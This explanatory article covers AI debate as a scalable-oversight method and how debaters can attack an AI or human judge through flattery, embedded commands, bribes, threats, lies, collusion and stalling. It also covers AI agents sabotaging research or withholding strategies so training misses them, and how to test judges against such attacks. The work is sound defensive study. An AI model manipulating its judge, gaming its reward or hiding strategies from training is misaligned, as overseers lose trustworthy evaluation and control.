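# Adversaries that attack the judge in AI-judged debate

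## How AI-judged debate works and what counts as attacking the judge

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a judge decides which of them has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check directly, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and it usually knows less than the debaters do. The method is attractive because hearing both sides may help a weak judge settle questions it could not settle alone. The judge's weakness also leaves the method open to attack, because the debaters' reward depends on the verdict and a debater can influence it by means unrelated to the question, such as flattering the judge or writing a sentence that the judge mistakes for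 an order.

### The debate game

In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the full transcript and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater gains whatever the other loses, so each has a reason to expose any weakness in the other's case.

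Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard only these answers would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now knows two things it had not thought of, without anyone having to list every fact about both places. A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues argue that if both players are strong, the path they pick is good evidence about the whole tree.

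All of this depends on the claim that, in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test in each setting. Where it holds, they hope that in the game's Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Counting prime numbers shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below a number so large that the judge cannot count them. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the figure for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and Bob picks again, until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of 2^n numbers takes about n splits. The judge can therefore catch a false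 total with some addition and one primality test.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. The judge is a fast procedure H that returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject. A judge working alone computes H(q) for a question q, which covers P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly. If one adviser supplies a supporting statement x, the system accepts when H(q, x) = 1 for some x. This covers NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If an opponent then replies with y, the system accepts when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. If the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

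The theorem assumes that the designer can choose the judge for each problem, but nobody chooses a person or a language model in that way. The formula also counts any x that makes H return 1, whether x wins because it is right or because H misreads it.

A small experiment in the same paper hinted at this problem. The judge was an image classifier, which Irving and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels and then kept fixed. Two debaters saw the full image, committed to different digits, one of them true, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. The liar still won some debates, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules let debaters reveal only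 lit pixels, so the honest debater could not point to the dark spot where an 8 would have been bright. A thorough search for wins had found a weakness in the fixed judge that the honest debater could not correct under the rules.

Later versions of the game differ in who argues for what. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers so that nobody has to lie. In their experiment, however, they assigned one debater the false side, and many later researchers have done the same. In another common form, a proposer offers an answer and a critic argues that it is wrong.

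Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback. Each consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. When people played every role, judges answering hard questions about stories they had not read were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy.

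### AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, and a training run needs many verdicts, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict what a human judge would decide. They argued that this model could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. In much current work, a language model reads the transcript and decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, regard using a previous-generation model to judge its successor as a natural way to develop models. They sampled their judge eight times on each debate and split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

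Present evidence casts doubt on whether an AI judge is a fair substitute for a human one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people and several AI models debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges with no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because many AI judges probably knew the facts from their training data and had little room to improve, whereas the study deliberately included many people who began with a false belief. Still, a result about human judges clearly can't be assumed to hold for AI judges without a new test.

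People use debate either to get a verdict or to train a model. To get a verdict, they run the debate and act on the judge's decision. When training a model, they use the verdict as a reward to adjust the debaters' weights, so that whatever won becomes more likely next time. Irving and colleagues had training in mind. Once training is over, the system can answer questions without a debate.

Attacks on the judge matter in both uses, but training, unlike a one-off debate, can also teach debaters to make them. Kenton and colleagues describe the general problem, reward hacking, as a model learning to exploit systematic errors in its reward signal. If an evaluator tends to overrate confident answers, training makes answers more confident whether or not they improve. Typically, the reward keeps rising while the quality of the work falls. In debate, the judge supplies the reward, and judge hacking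 occurs when debaters pick up attacks on the judge through selection or training. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

### What makes a move an attack

A judge attack is a move that raises a debater's chance of winning without giving the judge any reason that bears on which answer is right. Such a move counts as an attack regardless of the verdict. A debater with the right answer can also attack the judge, and if it wins that way, checking whether the verdict was correct won't reveal the attack.

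As a working test, a move counts as a judge attack if it would help the false side as much as the true side and would still work if its content were irrelevant to the question being debated.

The idea behind asking about both sides is older than AI debate. As Ravid recounts in *Asymmetric Weapons*, the blogger Scott Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, meaning that under good conditions it is stronger in the hands of whoever is right. A judge attack is a symmetric weapon because it helps the side using it whether or not that side is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same rhetorical tactics to the true side in some debates and the false side in others. Human verdicts shifted toward whichever side used them.

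Asking whether a tactic works for either side is not enough to identify an attack, because clear writing also helps any debater who has something to say. We also need to ask whether the tactic still works when the content is irrelevant. If tidy prose keeps winning even with irrelevant content, the judge is rewarding the tidiness.

This invented dispute applies the test. A pump adds 8 litres a minute to an empty 240-litre tank, and a leak removes 2. How long does the tank take to fill? Alice says 40 minutes and Bob says 30. Alice points out that the leak, which Bob left out, reduces the gain to 6 litres a minute, and 240 divided by 6 is 40. Bob replies that, according to the question, someone sealed the leak before the pump started. He then repeats three times, in different words, that 240 divided by 8 is 30. He also compliments the judge on its feel for practical problems, and finishes by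 telling the judge to record a win for Bob.

Alice's rebuttal is a sound argument. It works because the leak is part of the problem, and the same arithmetic cannot support 30.

The sealed leak is a lie, and lies serve the false side at least as well as the true one, so the question about sides would flag it. The question about content clears it, since the claim has force only because a sealed leak would make 30 the right answer; a sealed leak in some other tank would not help Bob. It is a bad argument that Alice can answer by quoting the question being debated, and debate is meant to punish this kind of dishonesty. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, leave lies out of their mathematical model because lying does not help a debater if an opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check and penalise it. Both conditions matter. If the rules end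 the debate with Bob's speech, Alice cannot answer the lie, and the fault is in the order of turns.

Bob's repetition, compliment and instruction, by contrast, give Alice nothing to refute. The repetition adds no reason, and Alice could repeat the case for 40 just as easily. The compliment and the order to record a win would fit equally well in a debate about medieval trade. The order is an embedded instruction, which is text in a debater's speech that the judge may take as a command when it should read it as argument. Alice can only tell the judge what Bob is doing, and Irving and colleagues hoped that this would be enough. They considered whether a debater could take over a human judge's mind through text alone, and proposed keeping statements short so that such an attempt would need many turns and the opponent could win by exposing it. Only testing can show how far an AI judge discounts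 a move once the opponent has exposed it.

The definition also includes the effect on the judge. If the judge ignores Bob's compliment, Bob has attempted an attack and failed. An evaluator will want to record attempts and successes separately, since a habit that doesn't sway one judge may win debates in front of another.

Some moves are hard to classify as either legitimate argument or an attack on the judge. Suppose Alice does the arithmetic and then adds, truthfully, that a named professor of hydraulics subtracts leaks in the same way. Expert agreement is some evidence. It may be the best evidence available to a judge that cannot do the calculation, and it should favour the true side as long as experts are right more often than wrong. But this judge can divide 240 by 6, so the professor's agreement adds almost nothing. Bob could also truthfully cite an equally eminent engineer for the uncontroversial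 point that filling time depends on the pump.

A sensible test is to keep the professor's title but replace the opinion with a true remark about something else. If the verdict moves just as far, the title caused the change and the citation functions as a judge attack. If the effect disappears, the judge was using the content. It also matters whether the judge can verify a citation. Michael and colleagues' software highlighted verbatim quotations from the story, so their judges knew which words were really in it. A judge that has to take the professor on trust is in a much weaker position, because an invented professor would be as persuasive as a real one.

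### Failures that only look like attacks

A judge can reach a wrong verdict without being attacked. In some debates in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge made up its own counterexamples, often with faulty arithmetic, and overruled a conclusion both debaters agreed on, though neither had done anything to cause this.

In collusion, the debaters stop opposing each other, whereas in a judge attack the attacker's opponent is still trying to win. Debate depends on each debater having a motive to expose the other, which zero-sum rewards supply. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but decided that this would make matters worse because the two could then tell consistent lies. Kovařík and Carey describe such collusion as an agreement not to tell on each other, which could arise if both debaters are rewarded whenever both answers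 look good. Even a sound judge can then go wrong, because neither debater raises the objection.

Arguments can also be too long or too intricate for anyone to check. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define these as arguments with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. The honest debater may be certain that something is wrong but unable to say where. Such an argument addresses the question throughout and would not persuade the judge if its content were irrelevant, so it does not meet the test for a judge attack. Making the judge immune to flattery and embedded instructions would not protect against it, and the remedy has to come from the design of the debate game.

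Stalling is closer to a judge attack. Kovařík and Carey study it in a simplified game where the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and every argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge updates its beliefs perfectly but hears only a limited number of arguments. Suppose a question's true answer is 1, and that answer is then multiplied by a factor that is 0 if feature x equals 1 and feature y does not, and 1 otherwise. Feature x is so unlikely to equal exactly 1 that the factor doesn't change the judge's initial estimate. If both features do equal 1, the true answer is still 1, but the dishonest debater can reveal x and lower the estimate to 0. The honest debater must then use a turn to reveal y and restore it. With enough such pairs of features, the honest debater runs out of turns. Stalling exploits a limit of the judge, but it isn't a judge attack because every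 statement is true and relevant.

The judge in that model computes without error, so a debater cannot sway it with flattery or threats. Kovařík and Carey warned that debaters facing a real judge might find a bug in the debate software, or something like a bug in a human judge, and might turn to bribery or coercion. They noted that a bribe or threat can work if the judge believes the debater can carry it out, even if the debater cannot. Both tactics meet the definition of a judge attack, since they have no bearing on the question and are as useful to the false side as to the true one. An AI judge that sees only a transcript may have no way to check whether a promise or threat is empty. Kovařík and Carey suggested holding a second debate on whether a debater is arguing fairly, but conceded that this could be harder to judge than the original question.

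## Deciding whether debaters may manipulate the judge

Before choosing questions or models, an evaluator has to decide what the debaters may do to win. This decision is part of the threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and may do in a test. It also determines what the judge's measured accuracy means. A judge that is right in 85% of debates when both debaters stick to the evidence may do far worse when one of them gives it orders.

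### Four levels of permission

The most cautious choice is to tell debaters to keep to the facts, so that they may interpret the evidence as they like but not invent any. If the judge does well, the evaluator learns that argument can help this judge when debaters follow the rules. Debate is unlikely to work with a judge that fails even under these conditions. But a good result doesn't show that debaters would keep following the rules once they were rewarded for winning, or that the judge could cope if they stopped. Rule-following debaters can also cause harm, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out, because a debater can be honest and stay within the task while still using the transcript to disclose information it should not.

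An evaluator can go further and assign one debater a named rhetorical tactic. Liu and colleagues did this with debates about detective stories. Both debaters had to keep to the facts of the story, but one also used a tactic such as professional jargon or padding. The tactics moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That figure is half the gap between a side's chance of winning when it used a tactic and when its opponent did, so the full swing was about 17 points. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single tactic.

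Two features of the design make the result hard to apply to a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six AI judges toward the side using the tactic and none away from it, so they tested only manipulation already known to work on some judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the tactic. If they had found no effect, that would have been evidence only that these four tactics are harmless at the strength used. An evaluator can't use this method to learn about tactics that nobody thought to assign.

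An evaluator who selects or trains debaters by how often they win doesn't have to think of tactics in advance, because whatever wins survives. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolved debate strategies for persuasiveness on reading-comprehension questions, where the debaters had the text and the judge did not. It measured win rate separately from judge accuracy. Each debater argued both answers and the results were averaged, so a win rate above 50% marks the more persuasive debater. Win rate alone can't distinguish better arguments from attacks on the judge. It would be encouraging if accuracy held up while debaters became much better at winning, but this would show only that this much optimisation pressure found no damaging attack on this judge.

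Finally, the evaluator may let debaters do anything the text channel allows, including embedding instructions to the judge. A judge that stays accurate against competent attackers has resisted the attacks they tried. But it may have done so by ignoring the debate and answering from its own knowledge, in which case the debate can't help it either. The evaluator therefore also needs to measure the judge's accuracy without a debate.

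These levels are not neatly ordered from least to most dangerous. A debater that may only quote verified passages but has trained for weeks against the judge could easily be more dangerous than an untrained one with no rules, even though it has less freedom.

It also matters which side may attack. Suppose the judge would reach the right answer in 80% of debates on argument alone, and attacks decide 30% of debates regardless of the arguments. If only the false side attacks, accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If both sides attack equally well, the true side wins half of the debates that attacks decide, and accuracy is 71%.

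### What two earlier evaluations allowed

Two much-cited evaluations of debate did not task the debaters with attacking the judge, though their rules restricted debaters less than that suggests. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. They prompted existing models and trained none. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

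Each debater was prompted to use evidence and a "scholarly yet assertive tone" to persuade the judge. The prompt limited each turn to 150 words, partly to reduce any bias toward long answers, and included a warning that repetition would lose points. On tasks where only the debaters could see the source article, software marked whether each quotation appeared in it. The prompt did not require honesty, and it neither prohibited nor encouraged flattery or commands.

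The prompt for consultants in the same study said that winning was the primary objective, "not absolute honesty". The debater prompt contains no such sentence. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on every type of task. The most likely reason is that consultants had no opponent, but the difference in wording could also have contributed.

To find persuasive speeches, Kenton and colleagues drew four candidates for each turn and had the debater's own model, not the judge, pick the most persuasive. This selection method cannot target a weakness that only the judge has. They also noted that developers had trained these models to be honest, which may have handicapped the debater defending the wrong answer.

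Kenton and colleagues then read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had erred. In the 12 logic puzzles, the judge's own faulty reasoning caused 11 of the errors, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The causes varied more in the 12 debates on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Six errors stemmed from an ambiguity in the question, and in two the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. Kenton and colleagues attributed none of the 24 errors to flattery or embedded instructions, but the debaters had not been encouraged to try either, so this reveals little about how the judge would have reacted.

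In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) reused those prompts with 20 questions from each of four datasets and a wide range of models. They rated judges and debaters on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below their opponent wins about one game in eleven. On most of the datasets, more capable models were rated higher as judges but about the same as debaters. The researchers found this promising because it suggested that a good overseer might remain effective against extremely persuasive agents.

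The flat line doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Each test paired one judge model with one debater model, so a stronger debater strengthened both the true side and the false side. Engels and colleagues say this result is expected in an adversarial game. They also assume that both debaters engage faithfully, and they treat as out of scope the possibility that some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true. In their other three games, they told the adversary to deceive its overseer, for instance by hiding a backdoor in code, but they gave the debaters no comparable instruction. Even so, they estimated that oversight through debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time across a 400-point capability gap, compared with 50% for a judge choosing at random.

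Small changes in the wording of the debaters' prompts can move an evaluation from one level toward another. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their debaters to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic and to remember that winning came first. Anyone comparing accuracy figures across studies should read the prompts beforehand.

### The case for permitting attacks

The argument for letting debaters attack has three premises and a conclusion:

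1. Debate is a way to supervise models that developers reward for winning.
2. Reward strengthens whatever wins, including judge attacks.
3. Debaters that follow a polite prompt leave winning attacks unused.
4. So a test with polite debaters overstates how safe debate will be in training.

The first premise comes directly from the original proposal by Irving and colleagues. It holds for training but is weaker for a one-off debate where nobody will reward the models for the verdict. In that case, polite debaters may be representative of the debaters the judge will meet.

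The second premise needs a qualification, because reward can only strengthen behaviour that a debater tries. A model with thorough honesty training might never try flattery and so never discover that it earns reward. But a developer cannot rely much on this if its safety argument requires debaters to search thoroughly, as the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues does. They fear that a model might deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, for example by holding back good counterarguments it wants to hide. They therefore want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up substantial reward. A debater that passes up no reward will also attack the judge wherever doing so earns more reward. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration does not necessarily improve outcomes when the reward is bad.

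Researchers will have to test the third premise on each model, because a debater prompted to be polite may not stay polite once training rewards it for winning.

If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows for any judge that attacks can sway. The premises don't establish how large the overstatement is, and it could be zero for a robust judge. A clumsy attacker might make the judge more accurate, since every sentence of flattery in a 150-word speech replaces an argument for the wrong answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, draws a similar practical lesson for reinforcement learning in general. Its *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists deliberately misaligned agents, built as controlled testbeds, among its research priorities.

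### Objections and replies

Attacks on the judge can hide what the evaluator wanted to measure. If one embedded instruction decides every debate, the verdicts don't show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. A researcher could then abandon a sound method because the judge used to test it follows any instruction it is given. For a developer about to use that judge as a source of reward, though, the fact that attacks decide the debates is the most important finding. The risk of hiding the intended measurement is a good reason to run the debates without attacks as well.

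Another objection is that engineers can close some channels, so attacks through them don't matter. Word limits and quotation checks already do this in part. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) takes the idea further in a setting where one model makes claims to a person. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, and the guarantee depends on the rate at which a check passes a false claim and the rate at which the person carries out a check wrongly. Eloquence can't directly get a claim accepted, but it could lead the person to carry out a check wrongly, and the second rate would have to include those errors.

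It is reasonable to leave out attacks that the finished system will make impossible, provided somebody has tested that the protection works. However, much manipulation is in the same sentences as the argument. Software might remove a command addressed to the judge, but removing a confident tone without changing the content is much harder.

The objection about today's judges is harder to answer. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, did no better with a debate than without one, and current models are far more capable. Later judges may not share the weaknesses found in such a model. An AI judge is also not a reliable substitute for a person. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) warns that AI judges are limited as replicas of human judgment, particularly on subjective matters where the judge's prior beliefs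 count.

These are reasons not to quote an attack's success rate as a fact about debate in general. A developer still needs to test the judge it is about to use, because training will reward debaters for exploiting that judge's current weaknesses. Better judges may not solve the problem, because debaters will improve too, and debate is meant for cases where they are more capable than the judge. Replacing the AI judge with a person doesn't avoid the problem either, since the tactics in Liu and colleagues' study swayed human judges.

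### Running both conditions

An evaluator can avoid this choice by running the same questions, models and judge twice, once with debaters told to keep to the facts and once with attacks permitted, and reporting both accuracies and the difference. Suppose that permitting attacks lowers judge A's accuracy from 80% to 77% and judge B's from 88% to 62%. Judge B is the better choice for debates between trusted models, but it would be a poor source of training reward, for which judge A is much safer. An evaluator who ran only one of the two tests would pick the wrong judge for one of these uses.

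The difference is still an imperfect measure of manipulation. Debaters told to keep to the facts may flatter the judge anyway, and models trained to be honest may attack weakly even when permitted. Both make the difference smaller than it should be, so a small difference is reassuring only if the transcripts contain competent attacks. Some of the difference may also come from poorer argument, if debaters attack the judge instead of arguing their case. Separating the effect of manipulation from that of poorer argument requires further controls.

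Attacks can also damage the training signal without changing the judge's accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes scoring a protocol by its "agent score difference", which measures how far the protocol favours truth-telling over deception. Suppose a judge votes eight times and divides the reward in proportion to the votes. If attacks reduce the true side's votes from six to five, the majority verdict is still correct and accuracy does not change, but the true side's lead in reward halves from 0.5 to 0.25.

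Running debates both with and without manipulation of the judge roughly doubles the cost, and which result to act on still depends on what it is for. A claim about training should be based on debates where the debaters may manipulate the judge, preferably after they have been optimised against it to some extent.

### How much judge error a safety case can tolerate

No set of permitted attacks will uncover every weakness, so anyone relying on debate has to decide how much judge error is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues address this in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent doing AI research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. They mainly examine the danger of sabotage, such as faked results, and hope that debate training will make the agent honest enough to prevent it.

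Buhl and colleagues worry less about the judge's random mistakes, which training averages out, than about systematic error, such as that caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions. In their scheme, a model simulates the human judges, so they need to show that the human judgments do not systematically stray too far from reality and that the simulation does not stray too far from the human judgments. Trial debates on mathematics, where the answers are known, could help show the first, but the results might not carry over to questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues also leave open what level of error is low enough.

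Even a small systematic error matters in their analysis. Let ρ be the most harm a single decision can do, k the delay before the developer retrains the system, and T the number of decisions. With a perfect reward, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than roughly ρk√T. If the trained system still errs in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound gains a second term, ρε′T. Per decision, the first term shrinks toward zero as T grows, but the second stays at ρε′ however long training continues.

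Because nobody can tell where the reward fails, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does the worst possible damage. They try to arrange the setting so that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can get past the judge. They also have a version of the model debate each finished research paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of surviving each debate, its chance of surviving five would be one in 100,000. But an attack that works on the judge every time would get a false paper through all five. Buhl and colleagues recognise that a saboteur would need manipulation this robust, and argue that their setting would make it infeasible. They concede, however, that the overall case is not strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input to be among its hardest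 parts.

Theorists have since improved the debate game the sketch relied on. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees instead of average-case ones. It covers the same class of problems, those whose answers do not flip when intermediate probabilities change slightly. People still have to supply the judgments that verify the debate, so the problem of systematic error remains.

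Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests making the rules tolerate such error. He assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. He hopes that errors in known places can be handled by other means. In his version, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of questions, covering at most a fraction ε of μ, and replace the human judge's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors.

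Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite ten answers. If Alice's whole case depends on one answer, Bob overwrites it and she loses. If she has eleven separate arguments, each resting on a different answer, at least one survives. To keep Bob consistent, Irving proposes freezing a copy of him at the start and consulting it about which questions to reject. Both debaters can then anticipate what the copy will do, and sampling randomly from μ can show whether it rejects too often.

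Choosing μ is a serious difficulty, as Irving himself explains. It might be the distribution of questions people normally meet, or of those that trained debaters end up asking them. A person who errs on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong nearly every time if the debaters learn to steer toward that 1%.

In a reply to the post, Wei Dai asked how to set ε when many important questions have no known answers to check against. Irving offered two approaches. Where more time and expertise make answers more accurate, researchers can compare ordinary judgments with ones made with more time and expertise, though they would also have to know μ, which is hard. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error allowance the protocol can tolerate on the task, but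 doesn't show whether the judge's real error rate is below it.

Dai also doubted that many questions have arguments robust enough to win. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that correctly answers whether any given computer program will ever stop, and holding a debate about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of the oracle's answers, so Bob could overwrite them all within his allowance. This works if Bob chooses what to overwrite after seeing the question, as he does in Irving's protocol. Irving's reply did not address the example.

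Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that a single error rate can't capture the difference between human errors that are mostly random and the very directed, predictable ones that manipulation can produce. Irving's rule partly allows for this, because Bob may place the errors wherever they hurt Alice most, but it does not allow for manipulation that makes errors more frequent than ε. An error rate measured on calm, neutrally worded questions could be far lower than the rate when judges face debaters trained to win. Irving notes that researchers can always observe which questions trained debaters generate. To estimate ε for those questions, they would have to include debates in which the debaters were free to attack the judge.

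## Designing a test that separates manipulation from argument

If the judge's accuracy falls when debaters are allowed to attack it, weaker arguments may account for some of the fall. An evaluator can isolate the effect of an attack more cleanly by taking a finished debate and making two separate copies, adding a single attack to one side's speeches in the first and to the other side's in the second, and changing nothing else. The evaluator needs both copies because an attack on the judge, unlike a sound argument, should help the false side as much as the true one.

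### Building matched debates

The test starts with questions that have a ground truth, a known correct answer that the evaluator hides from the judge and uses only for scoring. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* surveyed the available benchmarks, found most of them either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled, and settled on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. Test cases check the programs, and a puzzle solution counts only if it matches a hidden grid exactly. Labels must be reliable because a wrong one reverses the result, making a judge that resisted an attack appear to have fallen for it.

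The ground truth also has to match what the judge is deciding. In their work on debate training, Kenton and colleagues scored mathematical solutions by the final answer alone. If a critic points out a real gap in the reasoning behind a correct answer and the judge then rejects the answer, the score records an error even though nobody attacked the judge. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to go by the final answer, but a judge that has spotted a flaw in the reasoning may then have to work out the answer itself.

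If the evaluator assigns an answer to each side, the two answers must conflict. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements, ten for each of ten topics, and made each debater argue in line with a general position on the topic. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit loose wording until both sides were defending much the same claim.

The test works best with questions of medium difficulty. On easy questions, the judge may lean toward the attacker without changing its verdict, and on questions where it can only guess, it may follow any cue.

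Next, the evaluator records the judge's verdict on the question alone, and again after a debate with no attack. Carro and colleagues took both readings from the same judge, each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. One reading per debate is not enough with an AI judge, because the same model can give different verdicts on the same transcript. If a judge favours the true side 75% of the time on some debate, two single readings will disagree 37.5% of the time with no attack at all. Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times, which gives a share of votes and lets an evaluator see a drop from six votes to four as clearly as a changed verdict.

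The evaluator then rewrites one side's speeches to include the attack, keeping the facts and arguments the same and leaving the opponent's speeches unchanged. Under a word limit, an attack takes up space that argument could have used, so the evaluator also needs a control version in which neutral remarks replace the same sentences. Suppose the true side wins 70% of debates with its full speech, 64% when neutral remarks replace two sentences of argument, and 73% when flattery replaces them. The effect of flattery is 9 points, the difference between 73% and 64%. Comparing the flattery version with the full speech would show only 3 points, because removing the two sentences of argument lowers the win rate by 6.

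Keeping the opponent's speeches fixed measures how the judge reacts to an unanswered attack. Rerunning the debate with an opponent that can respond shows how much exposing the attack helps.

The evaluator repeats all this with an equally strong attack on the other side. The evaluator should also run each version in both speaking orders, as Carro and colleagues did, turning 100 debates into 200. AI judges have their own order and length preferences, which need separate tests. Running the clean debate and the two attacked versions in both orders produces six transcripts per question, or ten with the neutral controls.

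### Why average accuracy can hide an attack

Suppose a judge is right in 70% of clean debates. When the true side attacks, accuracy rises to 79%, and when the false side attacks, it falls to 61%. If each side attacks in half of the debates, average accuracy is still 70%. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the attack has no effect, although it raises the attacker's win rate by 9 percentage points whichever side uses it.

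The shift toward the attacker is half the gap between the attacked conditions, (79 − 61) / 2 = 9 points. The overall change in accuracy is the average of the attacked conditions minus the clean accuracy, (79 + 61) / 2 − 70 = 0.

Results of 72% and 54% would still give a shift of 9 points, but the average would drop by 7, so the attack would also have made the judge worse at telling true from false, whichever side used it. Results of 82% and 66% would raise the average by 4 points, which would mean that whatever the evaluator added helped the true side more than the false side and probably contained some real reasons.

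Percentages can mislead when the judge is nearly always right. A judge with 95% accuracy can gain at most 5 percentage points but can lose far more, so statisticians often work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of an outcome divided by the chance of its opposite. An attack that raises the log-odds of a correct verdict by 0.5 takes this judge from 95% to 96.9%, and one that lowers them by 0.5 takes it to 92.0%. The attack is equally strong in both directions, though the percentages make it look more damaging when the false side uses it.

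Measuring a 9-point shift also takes many debates. If each attacked condition has 100 debates and the conditions are treated as separate groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. With 400 debates in each, it runs from about 6 to 12. Comparing verdicts on the same questions across conditions usually narrows the interval, because some questions are harder than others whatever the condition.

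Repeated runs on one question add less information than new questions. Eight readings of each of 100 debates amount to fewer than 800 independent observations, since the difficulty of the question affects all eight. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring this made one of their comparisons look more certain than it was. A paired bootstrap avoids the mistake if it resamples questions. The evaluator draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and keeps all the verdicts on each question together. Recomputing the shift for thousands of such sets shows how much it depends on which questions were in the test.

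### Sixty-eight detective debates

The study of rhetorical tactics by Liu and colleagues is a good model for this design, and its weaknesses are also instructive. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent rival. Each debater gave three speeches, first setting out some facts, then accusing its suspect, and finally rebutting the other side.

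To separate argument from manipulation, the researchers wrote the facts and conclusions for each speech in a content plan and the tactic in a separate style plan. The opening speeches were the same in every version of a story. For a manipulated version, an AI model rewrote only the later speeches of the side using the tactic. Each story had one clean debate and 16 manipulated ones, covering four tactics on two sides in two variants. The four stories gave 68 debates in total.

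| Tactic | What the debater does | Shift toward the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one early fact as the reference point | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Uses faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Restates ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
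| Verbosity | Speaks at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

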